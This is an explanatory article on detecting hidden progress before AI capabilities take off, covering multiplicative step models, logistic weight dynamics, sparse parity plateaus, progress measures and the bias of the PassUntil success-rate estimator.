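# Detecting hidden progress before an AI capability takes off

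## Why might a capability grow long before a test shows it?

Each step of a training run slightly changes a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to lower its error on a batch of examples. Many skills also grow gradually. On some tests, though, the score stays near zero, or near what guessing would give, through a long stretch of training or across a range of model sizes, and then climbs steeply. The flat stretch is the plateau, and the point where the climb begins is the take-off. Many papers call this pattern emergence.

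The usual definition of emergence comes from Jason Wei and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' performance curve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 such abilities. The survey gives the prediction of harmful capabilities as one reason to study emergence.

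A test score that stays at zero may mean that nothing is growing, or that something is growing steadily but is still too small for the test to register. In the second case, a finer measurement might detect the growth and might even predict when the capability will take off. The main argument for the second possibility comes from multiplicative models, in which success at a task (or the strength of a skill) is the product of several factors. One small factor then keeps the product small, however much the others have grown.

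### A product of steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, as a long calculation might, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right with probability p¹⁰. Now suppose training raises p at a steady rate, and the model attempts 100 such tasks once each.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Expected successes in 100 tasks | Chance of no success at all |
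|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 11 | below 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 35 | practically none |

The model in the top row already gets half of its steps right, yet it scores zero on the test about nine times in ten. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the success probability (the chance that one randomly sampled answer to the task is correct) by about six. This is the largest relative gain in the table, and the test is very likely to miss it. The last increase in p multiplies the success probability by only about three but adds 24 successes per hundred answers. Anyone plotting the score would place the take-off around p = 0.7, although p does not change in any special way there.

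In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training language models on single steps helps them solve problems with several steps. They built problems from four unusual algebraic systems, one of which disguises whole-number arithmetic behind a cipher, so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, and tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the number of operations, as it would if the chance of solving a problem were the product of the chances of getting each operation right. Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before this training, 22.6% had a success probability of at least 0.125 afterwards, and the average for that group was about 0.60.

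Wang and colleagues also compared the product of the step accuracies with the accuracy on the whole problem, and found correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that the product tracks whole-problem accuracy when successes are frequent enough to measure, but much weaker evidence for the plateau. Before the training, some of the Llama and Gemma models clustered near zero on both measures, so their results can't show whether the two rise together.

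They also say that a model which fails "despite exhaustive sampling" lacks the capability altogether, and in practice they treat 128 failures as enough to show this. But 128 failures are compatible with any success probability up to about 0.023. In their own example, a model has a 0.3 chance of success on each of five steps, which gives it a 0.0024 chance of solving the whole problem. That model would fail all 128 attempts, and so be counted as lacking the capability, about 73% of the time.

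This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which can easily fail to be true. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy for the model, with a success rate of 0.9 per step, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 0.1. The average per step is 0.5, as in the top row of the table, but the model solves about 17% of the tasks instead of the 0.1% a forecaster would get by multiplying the averages.

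### Skills that must come together

The factors need not come one after another. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture in stages. Each picture showed one object that was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight possible combinations. The training data included only four of them, a base case and three others that each changed one property. The researchers tested when the model would manage combinations it had never seen, such as the small blue triangle, which differs in two properties from the nearest training examples.

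The model produced rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the data (an epoch). Colour took longer, and up to the tenth epoch the pictures leaned heavily towards red, the majority colour in the training set. Around epoch 20 the model began to produce blue in the unseen combinations one change away from the training data. It began to do so for the small blue triangle only around epoch 40, and rather suddenly.

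To score a picture, Okawa and colleagues trained three simple classifiers, for shape, colour and size, and multiplied the probabilities the classifiers assigned to the correct answers. The score for the small blue triangle plateaued and then jumped. When they combined the same three probabilities additively, progress looked smooth.

Part of the suddenness comes from multiplying the results for shape, size and colour into a single score. The colour classifier's curve stayed low until late in training, which kept the score low even though shape and size were already in place. Multiplication explains how one lagging component can hide progress in the others, but not why colour came last or why it took off when it did.

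Okawa and colleagues add a small calculation that doesn't involve classifiers. Suppose a composed skill needs n simpler skills, and the model learns each of them with probability p in any time step and never forgets one. After t steps, it has all n with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With p = 0.01 and ten skills, this probability is 0.01 after 100 steps, 0.24 after 200 and 0.60 after 300, whereas the probability of having any single skill is already 0.63 after 100 steps. The calculation again assumes independence. The order of learning held only in part when they checked it on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, using gender, smile and hair colour as the three properties. The model learned one unseen combination before the training examples themselves, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to a gender imbalance in the data. They also warn against applying the results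 directly to large models.

### A product of weights

A different kind of multiplication takes place inside networks, and it can produce a plateau even when the answer is a single word. The usual test case is sparse parity, in which the network receives a string of bits (zeros and ones) and must output whether the number of ones at a few fixed positions is even or odd. The network is not told which positions count. If three positions out of 32 matter, there are 4,960 possible triples. Finding two of the three gives no better accuracy than guessing, because the third bit flips the answer half the time.

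Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained networks on five such tasks at once, with extra input bits to mark which task applies. Each task counts as one skill, and some turn up in the data far more often than others. Beside the network they set a model so simple that they could solve it on paper. For one skill, its output is

a · b · g(x)

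Here g(x) is the correct parity of the input x, written as +1 or −1, and a and b are two adjustable weights. The target is S · g(x), where the fixed number S is the full strength of the skill. Skill strength, R, is the average of the output times g(x), which measures how strongly the output correlates with the correct answer. In this model R equals a·b. The parity function is already built in, so training only has to increase a·b to S.

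Training lowers the squared error, and working out the slope of that error gives the speed at which each weight grows:

da/dt = ηP · b · (S − ab)
db/dt = ηP · a · (S − ab)

The learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment, and P is the share of training examples that belong to this skill. The thing to notice is that the speed of a contains b, and the speed of b contains a. If both weights start at 0.01, each gets only a hundredth of the push it would get if the other stood at 1. As one grows, the other speeds up. If a and b start equal, the two equations combine into dR/dt = 2ηP · R · (S − R), and the solution is the logistic curve, an S-shape:

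R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) · exp(−2ηPST))

R₀ is the skill strength at the start and T is the training time. Rearranged, the same formula becomes

ln(R/(S − R)) = ln(R₀/(S − R₀)) + 2ηPS · T

which is a straight line in T. An example makes the contrast plain. Let the skill start at one ten-thousandth of full strength, and let the line rise by 2 every thousand steps.

| Training steps | R/S | ln(R/(S − R)) |
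|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | −7.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | −5.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | −3.2 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 | −1.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| 6,000 | 0.94 | 2.8 |

On an ordinary plot, the middle column is flat for almost half the run and then changes abruptly. The right-hand column changes at a constant pace throughout. While R is tiny, S − R is practically S, so R grows by the same percentage at every step, but from such a small start this looks like no growth. With one weight instead of two, there would be no plateau, because the speed of a would be ηP · (S − a), which is greatest at the beginning.

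The length of the plateau depends only logarithmically on the starting value. In the example, a starting value ten times smaller delays the take-off by about 1,150 steps. The skill's frequency, P, matters far more, because the waiting time is inversely proportional to it. In one experiment by Nam and colleagues, a skill's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.6, which makes the wait for the fifth skill about 13 times as long as the wait for the first.

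Developers constantly monitor the overall training loss (the average error), but it shows little about a rare skill. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model in which the loss is roughly the summed frequency of all the skills the network has not yet learned. Learning a skill that matters in one prediction out of ten thousand lowers that sum by 0.0001. Many such drops in succession form a smooth curve.

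Nam and colleagues trace the logistic solution to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who found it for linear networks about a decade earlier. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) derives the same straight line for the weights of a two-layer network.

Unlike the simplified model, a real network has no parity function built in and must learn it. Nam and colleagues account for this with one correction, fitted to a network trained on a single skill, which makes growth 22 times slower than in the original formula. With that correction, the curves also predict when the other skills take off. They fit less well near full strength, which the real network takes longer to reach because several neurons contribute to the skill and each neuron follows its own S-curve.

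Two cautions apply to extending the straight line to other systems. First, computing R means correlating the output with the correct function g, which must already be known. That is trivial for parity, but no such function is available for "writes a working exploit". Second, the output in the two-factor model is faint but has the right sign from the first step, so a test that checked only the sign would give a perfect score immediately, even while the output's strength stayed flat. By contrast, a network scores at chance during the plateau only because the rest of its output drowns out the faint correct signal.

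### Two different claims

Both arguments multiply small numbers, but *Position* (2025), an essay that argues for solving simple layered models first, treats them as separate. In one, researchers define basic skills and study how they add up to complex ones. In the other, the two-factor model, emergence results from how weights grow during training.

The product of steps relates a finished model's success on a whole task to its success on the task's parts, and it would apply equally to a human clerk. One can check it by measuring success on each part and multiplying, but it doesn't predict how success changes over time. The product of weights describes training, and it applies even to tasks without separate parts. It predicts that while a skill is small, it grows by a constant percentage per training step.

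The two explanations can each hold without the other. A network whose single-step skills improve gradually from the start of training can still show a plateau on ten-step tasks, and parity learning shows a plateau on a task with a single answer. So evidence that errors multiply along a chain of reasoning, like that of Wang and colleagues, does not justify extending a straight line through early training data. In the ten-step table, each equal gain in per-step success multiplies the overall success probability by a smaller factor than the last (about 6.2, then 4.7, 3.8 and 3.2), so even the logarithm of that probability does not rise in a straight line.

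### Where the progress hides

There are three separate reasons why a test can read zero while something grows, and they call for different instruments.

The test may be too coarse to detect early growth. A test's resolution is the smallest difference in success probability it can detect, and 100 single attempts are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero. More attempts would turn up correct answers.

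A test can also hide progress if its score has a threshold. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 early in training and 0.3 later, while a wrong answer stays at 0.4. A test that takes the model's most likely answer marks both as failures, however many times it is run. Recording the probability itself would show the improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported cases of emergence arise this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that accuracy and exact match jump with scale while the probability of the right tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) follows a smooth curve.

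Even a continuous measure of a model's output will miss a change inside the network that does not yet affect the output. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such cases in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints (copies saved at successive moments of training). One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. They counted the skill as present once the right token was the most likely one, which is a threshold. But they also plotted the token's probability, and it too stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. They then took the later checkpoint's attention patterns (the weights that decide which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position) and inserted them into the checkpoint before the jump. Inserting the patterns from 16 attention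 heads, the units that compute them, produced most of the missing performance.

So the earlier checkpoint already held most of what the task requires, though its output gave almost no sign of it. The result is striking but has two weaknesses. Baherwani and colleagues picked the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer, which exaggerates the size of the effect. And for most of the run the checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so a smooth rise over several hundred steps would look like a jump.

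In a simplified transformer (the network type behind language models), one part can change before the output does. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reduces the analysis of such a model to two quantities, one for the attention and one for the feedforward weights that process what attention picks out. The feedforward weights must line up with their target before attention can learn anything, so they are already aligning during the plateau, while the loss barely falls. Mathematicians have proved that this kind of hidden progress occurs for sparse parity.

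### Training time, data and model size

"Later" on the horizontal axis of such a plot can mean more training of one model, more training data, or a larger model. The two-factor model gives a different curve for each, and the straight line appears only when the axis shows training time.

To study the effect of data, Nam and colleagues trained a network to the end on a fixed number of examples, d, of the skill. In their model, if d is below a critical number D, the skill's final strength as a share of its full strength is 1 − √(1 − d/D). Above D, the network learns the whole skill. They found that D = 800 fits their network. The formula then gives 13% of full strength with 200 examples and 29% with 400, a far more visible early signal than the logistic curve gives. But the skill grew more abruptly with data in the real network, which showed less of it at low d than the formula predicts. Nam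 and colleagues suspect that the network treats rare examples as noise.

The corresponding rule for network size is that a skill needs about four hidden neurons, and a network with fewer learns the skill partially, in proportion to the number it has. These results varied considerably between runs because some networks used their neurons for a rare skill before a common one.

Chance also affects when in training a skill appears. Baherwani and colleagues followed ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Runs of the same size differed in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The skill on the digit task appeared at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller models had not acquired it when training ended. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs acquired it, and larger models did so earlier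 on average. A sharp jump between finished models of different sizes may therefore be partly due to timing, because the larger model had taken off before training stopped and the smaller one had not yet done so. Wei and colleagues defined emergence by this kind of comparison between sizes.

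## What happens during the plateau when a network learns parity?

The most detailed answer comes from sparse parity, a task in which only a few of the many input bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task to find out whether the networks improve during the plateau or make no progress until a lucky step.

The algebra is simpler if the bits are +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. The label y is then the product of the k relevant bits out of n, so if bits 1, 2 and 3 matter, y = x₁x₂x₃. Multiplying a wrong guess such as x₁x₂x₄ by the label leaves x₃x₄, which is +1 exactly as often as −1, so only the product of all k relevant bits and no others correlates with the label.

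With n = 50 bits, of which k = 3 are relevant, there are 19,600 possible triples. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining triples, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. The hard part is the computation, because a method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent effectively does, needs on the order of n^k such averages.

Networks come fairly close to that limit. Barak and colleagues tried 15 configurations: two-layer networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, single neurons with unusual activation functions (the function that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output), and networks that multiply several weighted sums. They used inputs of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples per step. Every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least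 5 of 25 runs, for at least one of four learning rates. Transformers and the narrowest networks met this lenient criterion only with larger batches. For small n, the number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k (n^O(k)). The exponent was larger for larger n, so extrapolating from small parity tasks would predict take-off too early on large ones.

### Luck or progress

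Blind search would produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop in error. Training might change the weights at random until they happened to select the right bits. In that case, no measurement could predict the drop, because no progress would be building up beforehand.

If the network were searching blindly, it would have the same chance of success at every step, so about one run in ten would finish within a tenth of the average time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and found no successes near the start. When they trained repeatedly from the same initial weights with different random batches, the runs took off at similar times, whereas runs from different initial weights could take off at very different times. The initial weights therefore account for most of the variation in timing between seeds.

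Varying a network's width also tests whether each neuron searches separately. If so, a network a thousand times wider should succeed about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues varied the width from one neuron to three million, with 1,000 runs per setting, and found that the take-off time stopped improving at large widths. Extra neurons mainly got rid of the slowest runs.

When every label is correct, learning parity amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook method) does quickly. That method fails when some labels are wrong. The networks were not imitating it, because they still found the relevant bits in experiments where 49% of the labels were flipped at random.

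All this is good evidence against a search without memory. It doesn't say what accumulates.

### The signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues trace the progress to a small bias in the gradient, the list of slopes that training uses to adjust each weight. In a simple example, the input has five bits, of which only bits 1 and 2 are relevant. The network is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All five weights start at 1. The loss is the negative product of the label and the output, so it is lower when the two have the same sign.

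With equal weights, the neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, which is true of 16 of the 32 possible inputs. The slope of the loss with respect to weight i is minus the average of y·xᵢ, counting inputs where the neuron is inactive as zero.

For bit 1, y·x₁ equals x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Among the 16 active inputs, x₂ is +1 in eleven and −1 in five, so the average over all 32 inputs is 6/32 = 0.1875 and the slope is −0.1875. For bit 3, which is irrelevant, y·x₃ is the triple product x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 in seven of the active inputs and −1 in nine, so the average is −2/32 and the slope is +0.0625.

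Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope. The first step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three by a third as much, even though the relevant bits can't yet be identified from the neuron's accuracy. This happens because the label x₁x₂ tends to equal x₁ when most bits are +1, since x₂ is then probably +1. Over all inputs, however, x₁ has no correlation with the label.

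Fourier analysis reproduces these numbers and works for any n and k. It writes a function of bits as a weighted sum of parities, where the weight on each parity (its Fourier coefficient) is the average of the function times that parity. The majority function on five bits has a coefficient of 0.375 on each individual bit and −0.125 on each product of three. The neuron's on-off switch is (1 + majority)/2, so its coefficients are half of these, 0.1875 and −0.0625. In general, multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1. The Fourier gap is the amount by which the coefficient on k − 1 bits exceeds the one on k + 1 bits in absolute value.

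One example contributes only −1, 0 or +1 to each slope, so the difference becomes visible only after averaging over many. The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of the gap, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. The exact coefficients of majority give these values:

| Bits (n) | Relevant bits (k) | Slope on relevant bits (size) | Slope on other bits (size) | 1/gap² |
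|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 64 |
| 51 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 330 |
| 101 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 640 |
| 51 | 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 870,000 |
| 101 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 6,600,000 |

Doubling the total number of bits roughly doubles the required batch size when two bits are relevant and multiplies it by almost eight when four are. This fits the general rule of n^(k−1), where n is the total number of bits and k is the number of relevant ones. This kind of training seems unable to do much better. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each slope can learn parity with batches of about this size, which matches the theoretical minimum.

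The calculation does not work when k is odd. Majority on an odd number of bits has zero coefficients on products of two or four bits, so the neuron above would get no signal about a three-bit parity. Adding a constant term (a bias) to the neuron's weighted sum breaks the symmetry and restores the signal.

A more serious limitation is that Barak and colleagues' proof that a two-layer ReLU network learns parity assumes that the initial weights are all +1 or −1 and that each batch holds on the order of n^k examples. With batches that large, the relevant bits stand out after one step. The long plateaus in the experiments come from small batches, which spread the same averaging over thousands of steps while the weights drift. For other initial weights, Barak and colleagues computed the gap by brute force on 15-bit inputs and often found it comparable to that of majority. The same mechanism is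 therefore probably at work, but they leave the proof as an open problem.

### A plateau that can be solved exactly

Barak and colleagues analysed a simpler network to follow the plateau over time. The network divides the input into k equal blocks, each with exactly one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the k sums together.

On average over the data, the irrelevant weights receive no push at all. The relevant weight in each block grows at a speed equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. This is the coupling of the two-factor model, with k factors. If all of them start at the same positive value w₀, they stay equal, and

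dw/dt = w^(k−1)

Dividing by w^(k−1) and integrating gives, for k of at least 3,

w(t) = [w₀^(−(k−2)) − (k−2)·t]^(−1/(k−2))

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / ((k−2) · w₀^(k−2))

At that moment w becomes infinite, which is possible because this loss has no minimum. With squared error, w would level off at full strength. For k = 2 the solution is w₀·e^t, which grows exponentially but stays finite at every time t.

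With three relevant bits and w₀ = 1, the formula reduces to w = 1/(1 − t). The network stays inaccurate until w can outweigh the combined noise from the irrelevant bits of its block, which grows as the square root of the block's length. For blocks of 1,000 bits with irrelevant weights of ±1, the numbers are:

| Share of time to t* | w | 1/w | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 49.99% |
| 75% | 4 | 0.25 | 49.95% |
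| 90% | 10 | 0.10 | 49.2% |
| 95% | 20 | 0.05 | 45% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

Barak and colleagues prove a general version. For three or more relevant bits, the share of training time spent at 49% error or worse is at least 1 − C·(n/k)^(1−k/2), where C is a constant. With three relevant bits, that share is roughly 70% for blocks of 100 bits, 91% for 1,000 and 97% for 10,000. With four relevant bits, it is about 96% for blocks of only 100. The theorem concerns long inputs, and on shorter ones the plateau can be missing. With three blocks of ten bits each, for example, the error drops to about 44% almost at once.

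In this network, anyone who knew k and which weights to read could easily make a forecast. Because 1/w falls linearly, two early readings would fix t* exactly. Someone who saw w double in the first half of the wait and assumed exponential growth, as in the two-factor model, would expect w to take more than three times as long to reach 100 as it actually does.

The starting value also matters more with three or more factors than with two. With two factors, a starting value ten times smaller only adds a fixed delay, but it makes the wait ten times longer with three factors and a hundred times longer with four. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) finds the same pattern in deep networks with smooth activation functions. If r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the others start at ordinary size, the length of the first plateau does not depend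 on ε when r = 1, is proportional to log(1/ε) when r = 2, and is proportional to ε^(−(r−2)) when r is 3 or more. The total number of layers changes only the constant.

In their theory, the delay is also inversely proportional to the strength of the average correlation between the inputs and the label. Measuring this correlation in the data before training starts would give at least the scale of the delay. The theory doesn't cover parity, because no single bit correlates with the label, so the measured strength would be zero.

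*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies a case closer to k = 2. During the plateau, the overlap between the network and its target grows exponentially at a rate of 8/(p·p*) in the paper's units of time, where p and p* are the numbers of hidden neurons in the network and in the target. Because this rate is known beforehand, one can calculate the average time to escape the plateau from the rate and the size of the initial overlap.

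### Two ways to see it from inside

Barak and colleagues measured two hidden quantities in ordinary networks. The first is the Fourier gap, which they recomputed during training. They took the largest slope on any relevant bit, subtracted the largest on any irrelevant bit, and averaged over all 2^n possible inputs to remove the noise. In ten runs of a single neuron with a sine activation function, the gap was positive at the start and tended to grow. Their theory does not explain the growth. Computing the gap also requires knowing which bits are relevant, which is the answer to the task.

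The other measure, the largest change in any weight since the start of training, requires no such knowledge. An irrelevant weight moves like a random walk, so after t steps it has typically drifted in proportion to √t. A relevant weight also has a steady push, whose effect grows in proportion to t and eventually exceeds the random drift. Barak and colleagues plotted this measure beside the loss and compared it with training on random labels. The measure clearly differed between the two cases while the loss was still flat.

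The difference shows earlier when the push is larger. In the example with 51 bits and four relevant ones, the push on a relevant weight is about 0.0011 per step, against noise of about 0.7 with one example per batch. If the slopes kept their initial values, the steady part would overtake the random part after about 380,000 steps, or about 12,000 with batches of 32. Until about then, the largest weight change would look much the same whether or not there was anything to learn.

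Barak and colleagues showed that both measures change before take-off, but not that either predicts when take-off will happen. They did not fit a curve to early readings and extrapolate it, or check whether runs with faster weight movement took off sooner. They say they did not try to characterise how the weight movement develops. Their definition of a progress measure requires only that the quantity carry some information about the remaining time, and they point out that the step counter would qualify for a program working through a fixed list of candidates.

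The experiment with repeated initial weights is the better evidence that prediction is possible. If runs from the same initial weights take off at similar times, then the time must be predictable from those weights. But the only prediction method anyone has shown is to train the network once from those weights, which takes as long as waiting for the takeoff.

Later papers point out limits of both measures. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) calls the Fourier gap task-specific and offers general measures instead, though these can be interpreted less directly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier weight-based measures had not shown whether a network computes recognisable intermediate results before it succeeds. Directly probing the activations on other algorithmic tasks then revealed such results well before the loss dropped.

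*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) provides a more direct test by adapting the measures of Barak and colleagues to grokking, in which a network memorises a small training set and only much later gets new examples right. Barak and colleagues also saw grokking when they reused a limited set of parity examples. In Lin and Wang's main task, the network had to decide whether two whole numbers between 0 and 47 were both even or both odd, rather than one of each. Weight movement, which can be measured without knowing the answer, levelled off early in training and stayed flat during the plateau it was supposed to track. Their measure of growing features changed only when the test loss did. The task differs from sparse parity with fresh data, and early memorisation may account for much of the weight movement, but reused data are common in practice.

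Lin and Wang found a different signal. They copied a run at many points in its plateau, raised or lowered the weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) for 500 passes through the data, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later each copy succeeded. Early in the plateau, these changes had no consistent effect on the timing. Later, copies reliably succeeded sooner with more decay and later with less. In one example, this pattern appeared around passes 5,000 to 5,500, some 4,000 passes before the run reached 95% accuracy. They repeated the experiment on sparse parity and modular addition, using 239,260 altered copies in all.

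This shows that the training state changes while accuracy is still at chance. It gives no advance warning, though, because the only way to learn how a copy responded is to train it until it succeeds. Lin and Wang also hand-picked runs with long, clean plateaus. On the main task, 105 of 1,000 runs qualified, and they used 30 of those. On sparse parity, 24 of 508 runs qualified.

Even perfect knowledge of a network's features might not be enough to predict when it will take off. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves this for a network trained with a special update rule on a different kind of task. In one worked case, the network has learned useful features by step 13, but its loss does not fall by 3% of its reference value until step 6,091. Under the theorem, scaling down the output layer can make the plateau arbitrarily long. Two networks could therefore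 have the same features at the same point in training but take off at very different times.

### When the plateau shrinks, breaks up or never ends

Some networks learn parity with no plateau. Barak and colleagues trained wide two-layer networks whose neurons raise their weighted sum to the power k. The error fell roughly in a straight line from the start, and fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. ReLU networks still had plateaus at every batch size. Barak and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

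The length of the plateau also depends on the training method. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a modified form of gradient descent nearly removes the plateau in ReLU networks trained on a fixed set of parity examples. It typically succeeded after a few passes through the data when two of 400 bits were relevant, three of 100, or four of 50. Ordinary gradient descent stagnated for a long time on the same tasks. A forecast based on how long earlier models took would fail if developers then switched to a method like this.

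Parity is also an unusually opaque target because it has no intermediate goals. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same three-bit product, but a network can learn the first term, use it to find the second, and then find the third. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) summarises theory on such targets, called staircases, in which the largest jump between steps determines how long learning takes. The largest jump is one new bit in this example and three for plain parity.

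*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) shows how partial progress can appear in the loss. It uses tasks that combine two parities with NAND, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. A network that has learned only one of the parities can determine the output in the half of cases where that parity is 0, so its average uncertainty is half a bit. In one run, the loss dropped to almost exactly half a bit, stayed there until the network learned the second parity, and then fell again.

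A recent claim of hidden progress in transformers also depends on partial success. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) studies networks that must get 12 output bits right at once. It reports order in the outputs 20 passes before the score for whole answers crosses 80%. But the average score at that point is already 39%, so an ordinary test would have shown the rise.

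At the other extreme, a plateau may not end within any practical time. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with a little added noise, learn nothing meaningful about a parity once it involves enough bits. The proof relies on the rapid shrinking of the Fourier coefficients of threshold functions such as majority. The table of slopes shows the same decline, which here continues until the signal is too small to detect through the noise.

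A network on the plateau need not be trapped in a wrong solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that a tree-shaped model that can represent parity on all its input bits has no false minimum-norm local minima, even though gradient descent cannot learn parities in general in a feasible number of steps. The error curve of a run that will never learn parity can be as flat as that of a run shortly before take-off.

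## How can a success rate near zero be measured?

Researchers who study parity know which weights to watch, but nobody knows this for most language model skills, and the easiest thing to measure is the model's answers. If the measured success rate is zero because the test is too coarse, the remedy is to sample more answers. It is hard to know how many are needed, because the number depends on the unknown success probability.

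Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a procedure called PassUntil, which takes more samples on harder tasks. For each task in a test, it works like this:

1. Sample one answer from the model.
2. Check it immediately.
3. Repeat until r answers have passed, and record the total number of samples, K.
4. Estimate the success probability as r/K.

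If r is 1 and the 400th answer is the first correct one, the estimate is 1/400, or 0.0025. The score for the whole test is the average of these estimates. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stop sampling a task after 100,000 answers, or after 10,000 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. They used the scores to predict how well a larger model would do. Berti and colleagues list PassUntil among the methods for forecasting emergent abilities.

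Haldane (1945) explained the stopping rule in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, using blood cell counts as an example. Counting 1,000 cells gives 20% ± 1.3 for a common type, which is more precise than many purposes require, and 1% ± 0.31 for a rare type, which does not differ significantly from 2%. Counting until a set number of the wanted cells turn up gives similar relative precision for common and rare types.

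Before introducing PassUntil, Hu and colleagues ran a pilot with a fixed number of samples. They tested four small open models on two tasks, naming a film from a row of emojis and working out dates. They sampled 1, 100 or 10,000 answers per question and marked a question as passed if any answer was correct. The questions were very hard for these models, but the models passed most of them within 10,000 samples.

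That shows the success rates are above zero, but not that the models have begun to learn the skill. A model that picked a random day of the correct year would be right about once in 365 attempts, so it would almost certainly pass a date question within 10,000 samples. More relevant evidence comes from the models Hu and colleagues trained themselves, which have 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On several tasks, the small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size.

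### Why r/K is too high on average

Hu and colleagues point out that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of p under which the observed K is most probable. It is nevertheless biased, because its average over many runs is higher than the true success probability. They do not report the size of the bias, but it follows from the distribution of K. For r = 1, the average is

average of 1/K = p · ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

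With a true rate of 0.001, the average estimate is 0.0069, almost seven times too high. The excess comes from lucky runs. About 1% of runs succeed within the first ten samples and so give an estimate of at least 0.1, and these runs account for more than 40% of the average. The median estimate, about 0.0014, is much closer to the true rate. But a PassUntil score is an average over tasks, so lucky runs can dominate it, and a larger test set does not remove the bias.

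These figures are calculations from the same distribution, with no cap on the number of samples:

| Passes required (r) | Average of r/K at p = 0.0001 | Average of r/K at p = 0.001 | Apparent rise | Average samples at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00092 | 0.0069 | 7.5-fold | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 | 9.9-fold | 20,000 |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.0011 | 10-fold | 100,000 |
| 75 | 0.00010 | 0.0010 | 10-fold | 750,000 |

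With r = 2, the average estimate is about twice the true rate throughout the plateau, which hardly matters for a trend. With r = 1, the size of the error changes as the model improves, so the trend is wrong. A true thousandfold rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 looks like a rise of about 400-fold.

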